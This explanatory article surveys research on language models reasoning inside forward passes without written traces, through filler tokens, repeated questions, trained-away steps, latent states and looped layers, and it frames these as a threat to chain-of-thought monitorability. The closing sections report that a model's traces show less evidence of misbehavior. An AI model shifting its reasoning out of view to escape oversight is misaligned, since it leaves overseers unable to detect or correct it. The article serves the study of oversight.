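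A short solution can still be very hard to find. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, states that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if the determinant of its matrix of derivatives is a nonzero constant. In July 2026, Alpöge presented a three-dimensional counterexample that Claude Fable 5 had found. One can check a counterexample of this kind by calculating the determinant and showing that the map sends two different points to the same point. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), notes that this one is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

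A map in three dimensions consists of three polynomials, which have 105 coefficients in total if none has a degree above 4. Even if every coefficient is −1, 0 or 1, there are about 10⁵⁰ such maps. The solution fits on a page, but its length and the time needed to check it don't reflect the size of this search. A later model that saw the counterexample in training could write it down with almost no trace, so the minimum trace length for a single problem depends on what the model already knows.

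Most of the recent results are not of this easily checked kind. djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved in the six months to early December 2026. Among the 300 most-discussed, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the results found with AI.

Published successes also provide little information about how often a search fails. Adamczewski and Bloom call them "a numerator without a denominator", because companies seldom disclose which other problems they tried or how much they spent. A test with a fixed list of problems and a fixed budget makes both known. In their test, at $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, the expected cost per solution is about $10,000.

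## Reasoning that is not written down

A model only needs to write out the steps it can't do inside a forward pass. To add the numbers from 1 to 7, a network that can do three additions per pass has to write down one intermediate result, while a network that can do all six can give the answer directly. The minimum length of a trace therefore falls when models do more computation per token. Better training can let a model do more in each pass, extra positions without content can give it more computation before it answers, and some designs run the same layers several times before producing each token.

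### Answers without a trace

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, measured how well models solve math problems without writing out their reasoning. The prompt contained ten example problems with only their final answers, and the model had to reply immediately with a number. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, Claude 3 Haiku got 9.7% right, GPT-4.1 20.2%, Claude Opus 4 37.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 45.2%. With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, Opus 4.5 got 90.6%.

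Opus 4.5 scored 80% to 90% on well-known problems without a reasoning trace, however hard the problems were. It had probably memorised many of the answers, so Greenblatt assembled a new set of problems. A high score without a trace is evidence of computation inside the forward pass only if the model hasn't seen the answers.

Part of the improvement comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers usually measure success at this stage by perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a trace. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover,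 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation.

One plausible reason is that ordinary text often leaves out the working. If a book prints "17 × 24 = 408", a model that hasn't memorised the product can predict 408 only by calculating it within a single forward pass. To predict such text better, the model has to do more arithmetic without writing it down.

Models seem to have become much more capable without a written trace in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with reasoning prevented, Astra could do a far wider range of tasks than earlier models. Some of these tasks require an immediate number, so a model can't move its working into the visible answer. The card also cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which suggest that the time horizon without a trace may have grown about tenfold. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by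 how long people need, at which a model succeeds half the time.

### Filler tokens

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer, can help a model solve a problem even though they contain no information about it. The network runs all its layers at every position, and attention lets later positions use the results, so three hundred dots give the model three hundred more places to compute and store intermediate results.

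Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a four-layer transformer on a task that suits this kind of computation. In the simplest version, the input is a list of two-digit entries, and the task is to determine whether any three of them add up to a multiple of ten in both digits. For 05, 75, 22 and 13 the answer is yes, because the last three entries give 7+2+1 = 10 and 5+2+3 = 10. A network can assign one dot to each pair of entries. One layer adds the pairs, and the next checks whether a third entry completes any of them. Twelve entries make 220 triples but only 66 pairs, and the network can process all the pairs at once.

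The network reached 100% accuracy with dots but failed without them, even after five times as many training steps, and the gap widened as the lists grew to 12 entries. In a second task, the network had to count matching pairs, but it couldn't match the digits on a first reading because a marker at the end of the list determined how to decode them. The filler in this task repeated the list after the marker, and accuracy reached 94%.

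The network learned to use the dots only because its training data also included worked solutions whose parts were independent. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results did not teach it to use the dots. Most explanations people write have steps that depend on earlier ones, so a language model may learn little from ordinary text about how to use such filler.

Filler tokens let a model do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. A dot is the same whatever the network has computed, so unlike a written result such as "3+3=6", it carries no result back to the first layer. Attention can pass results from one dot to a later one, but they move up a layer each time. In a model with 28 layers, a chain of dependent steps therefore has to fit into those 28 layers, however many dots there are. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with polynomially many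 filler tokens can still solve only problems in TC⁰. If the usual conjecture is true, dots therefore wouldn't let it track the five cups through arbitrarily many shuffles.

Older language models gained nothing from filler. Dots didn't help LaMDA in 2022, and Pfau and colleagues cite similar results for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5. Greenblatt found that many newer models benefit. Greenblatt's filler was a count from 1 to 300 for competition problems and from 1 to 100 for generated arithmetic. In other runs, the prompt stated the competition problem five times or the arithmetic problem ten times.

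| Model | Problems | Question once | With filler | Question repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Competition | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Arithmetic | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Competition | 12.1% | 12.9% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4 | Arithmetic | 10.5% | 10.3% | 10.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Arithmetic | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Arithmetic | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |

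The content of the filler hardly mattered for Opus 4.5, which got 51% of the competition problems right with counting, 50% with dots and 51% with placeholder Latin. Its accuracy on arithmetic was 58.7% when the filler was a count to 100, but fell to 55.5% with a count to 1,000. Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, was the earliest model with a measurable gain from filler.

Repeating the question was more reliable than adding filler, and Gemini 3 Pro did much worse with filler than with neither. Repetition probably helps because a model reads from left to right, so it processes the start of the question without access to the rest. In the second copy, every position has access to the whole question, as in the second task of Pfau and colleagues.

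When questions were repeated, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that it estimated would take a strong secondary-school student three to four minutes. It correctly answered one that asked how many ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five and the next has three, so the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. The model did not correctly count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11, of which there are eight.

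Filler raised Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems by 6 points, about an eighth of the 45 points that written reasoning added. One would expect such a gap if many of the remaining problems need steps in sequence.

But the gains on arithmetic show that filler can help even when a problem looks serial. One of the generated problems was

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

where // means division rounded down. Five of the six operations have to happen one after another. Extra positions could still help within an operation, for example by working out 35 × 20 and 35 × 3 at the same time. Nobody has yet shown that the models do this, and Greenblatt leaves the study of their internal states to future work.

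### Training the written steps away

Training can move steps from the trace into the forward pass. In a method called implicit chain of thought, a model first learns to write complete solutions. Researchers then remove steps from the training examples one at a time until only the question and answer remain, so the model has to learn to do without each written step.

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a faster version of this method works for a form of parity. The network receives *n* bits and has to output the parity of a secret set of *k* of them. An earlier theorem shows that training on answers alone with noisy gradients can't do much better than guessing unless the number of examples or updates grows faster than any polynomial in *n*. Written intermediate steps make the task easy to learn.

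With *k* = 16, the full trace has 15 entries: the parities of 8 pairs of bits, 4 groups of four, 2 groups of eight, and all 16 bits. The first stage of training shows all the entries. The second blanks out the 8 pairs, the third also blanks out the 4 groups of four, and the last leaves only the answer. At each stage, one more layer learns to compute its part of the trace. This takes log₂ 16 = 4 stages, whereas removing one entry at a time takes 15.

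According to the theorem, a network with log₂ *k* layers learns the task with one update per stage, each using slightly more than *n*² fresh examples. The error on new inputs tends to zero as *n* grows. In a test with 30 bits, 16 of them secret, a four-layer network reached 100% accuracy, and each layer attended almost entirely to the two correct entries for each parity.

The proof depends on building part of the solution into the network. Preset gates allow each layer to write only at the positions for its own level of the calculation, and a special attention mask hides the levels above. Training also rounds the attention weights to whole numbers after every update, which stops small errors from spreading. Designers of a language model can't do this for problems whose steps they don't know, so the theorem is weak evidence about what large models internalise.

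It also doesn't escape the limits of fixed depth, because it needs another layer each time *k* doubles. The blanked entries remain as empty positions, where the network keeps its hidden parities, much as Pfau and colleagues' network used its dots.

The result helps explain why trained transformers usually need a trace for parity, even though some weights would solve it without one. In this case, training requires the written steps to find those weights, after which the steps can be dropped. A problem may therefore require a trace during training but not afterwards.

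### Steps in hidden states

Latent reasoning models keep intermediate steps in the network's internal states. Normally, a model turns its final internal state into a token and passes only that token to the next step. Coconut feeds the state itself back in, while CODI first adjusts it with a small extra network. Unlike filler tokens, these latent steps add serial depth. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so six latent steps add 72 layers of computation without producing readable text.

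In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained small models with both methods, using six latent steps. The table compares them with models that answer directly or write their steps. GSM8k-Aug contains arithmetic problems, and ProsQA contains questions about whether something belongs to a category, given a chain of "is a" facts.

| Test | Base model | Direct | Written steps | Coconut | CODI |
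|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k-Aug | GPT-2 Small | 16.8% | 41.6% | 33.1% | 42.2% |
| GSM8k-Aug | Llama 3.2 1B | 30.1% | 59.4% | 35.7% | 56.0% |
| ProsQA | GPT-2 Small | 76.0% | 74.2% | 98.0% | 81.6% |
| ProsQA | Llama 3.2 1B | 87.8% | 95.2% | 97.6% | 99.0% |

The latent steps seem to contribute nothing to the high scores on ProsQA. When the researchers removed all six, the models almost always gave the same answers. The researchers also trained models that could answer in all three ways, so that each way had the same training data. In these models, latent reasoning scored within 0.4 points of answering directly on ProsQA. Most of the earlier advantage must therefore have come from the training on worked solutions.

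On arithmetic, the models did depend on at least some of their latent steps, and the steps were often readable. Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted each hidden state into its ten most likely tokens and searched these for a known correct solution. For a question about how long it takes to finish 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each, the top tokens for successive states included 30, then 40, then 70, the results of the three steps in order. They found a complete solution for up to 65% to 93% of the correctly answered questions, depending on the model. They also used a second method that doesn't require a known solution and checks each candidate step by changing the prompt. It recovered a trace for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones.

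These figures may not carry over to larger systems. The models were small, and the problems took at most a few steps. Both methods also train a model to replace written solutions with hidden states, so it is unsurprising that the states resemble those solutions. Training with an outcome reward alone would do less to keep a model's latent steps in a form that people can read.

### Recurrent depth

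A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers repeatedly before it produces a token. If a 28-layer model ran its whole stack twice, it would apply 56 layers per token with no additional weights, but it would use about twice the computation.

The cups experiment of He and colleagues suggests how much extra depth can reduce the need for written reasoning. In one pass, an eight-layer network tracked about 110 rearrangements and a four-layer network about 30, so the smaller network would have to write down at least three intermediate arrangements to track 110. Repeated layers may be less useful than new ones because they share weights. A fixed number of loops also gives a fixed depth, so a long enough input would still require a trace.

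In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved GPT-6 Astra's performance but would make less of its reasoning visible. Kahn (2026), in *Fortune*, identifies the technique as recurrent depth and reports that OpenAI used it in only part of the architecture. According to Dong Jing's account of the report for Wallstreetcn (2026), OpenAI was also limiting the number of loops to keep the trace visible.

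OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company's most advanced models, including Astra, have less than twice the computational depth of GPT-4 (quoted in Chinese translation in IT之家's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议*, 2026). He added that reading traces was becoming less reliable for reasons unrelated to architecture.

Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that repeated layers add hidden computation before each token, as ordinary layers do. The model can still write a trace, but it may need fewer written steps. Making the model larger would have the same effect.

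It is therefore unclear how much recurrent depth contributed to Astra's ability to work without a trace. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives two explanations for the less informative traces: greater general capability and the reported loops. According to the paper, Ouro is the only open model family in which researchers can vary the number of loops, so they have few models on which to test the second explanation. Both explanations could be right, since the OpenAI study found that lower perplexity and some architectural changes each improve reasoning without a trace. The cups experiment shows that ability can grow faster than depth, so the increase in depth since GPT-4, though less than twofold, could still have contributed to the tenfold longer time horizon.

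### Comparing traces across generations

If a new model writes a third as much as its predecessor on the same problem, it may have dropped repetition, found a shorter method or done more of the work inside each forward pass. The token count doesn't distinguish these cases. On the visual puzzles in the first section, Kimi K3 wrote about 75 times as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra, but Astra may well have done more than a seventy-fifth of the work. Stronger models can also have a shorter optimal trace length because they can take larger steps.

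A model usually has a fixed number of layers per token, so a longer trace from the same model means more computation in sequence. Comparing different models requires multiplying the number of tokens by the depth of each pass, and companies seldom publish that depth. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes measuring how much serial computation a system can do without readable text. Developers could calculate this maximum from the system's design before training, but it would not show how much hidden computation a model uses on a given problem.

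When more of the work happens inside the passes, readers also see less of it in the trace. OpenAI reports that Astra's traces contain less incriminating information about misbehavior than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes Greenblatt, whose main concern is that further scaling could lead to models that reason almost entirely in hidden states.
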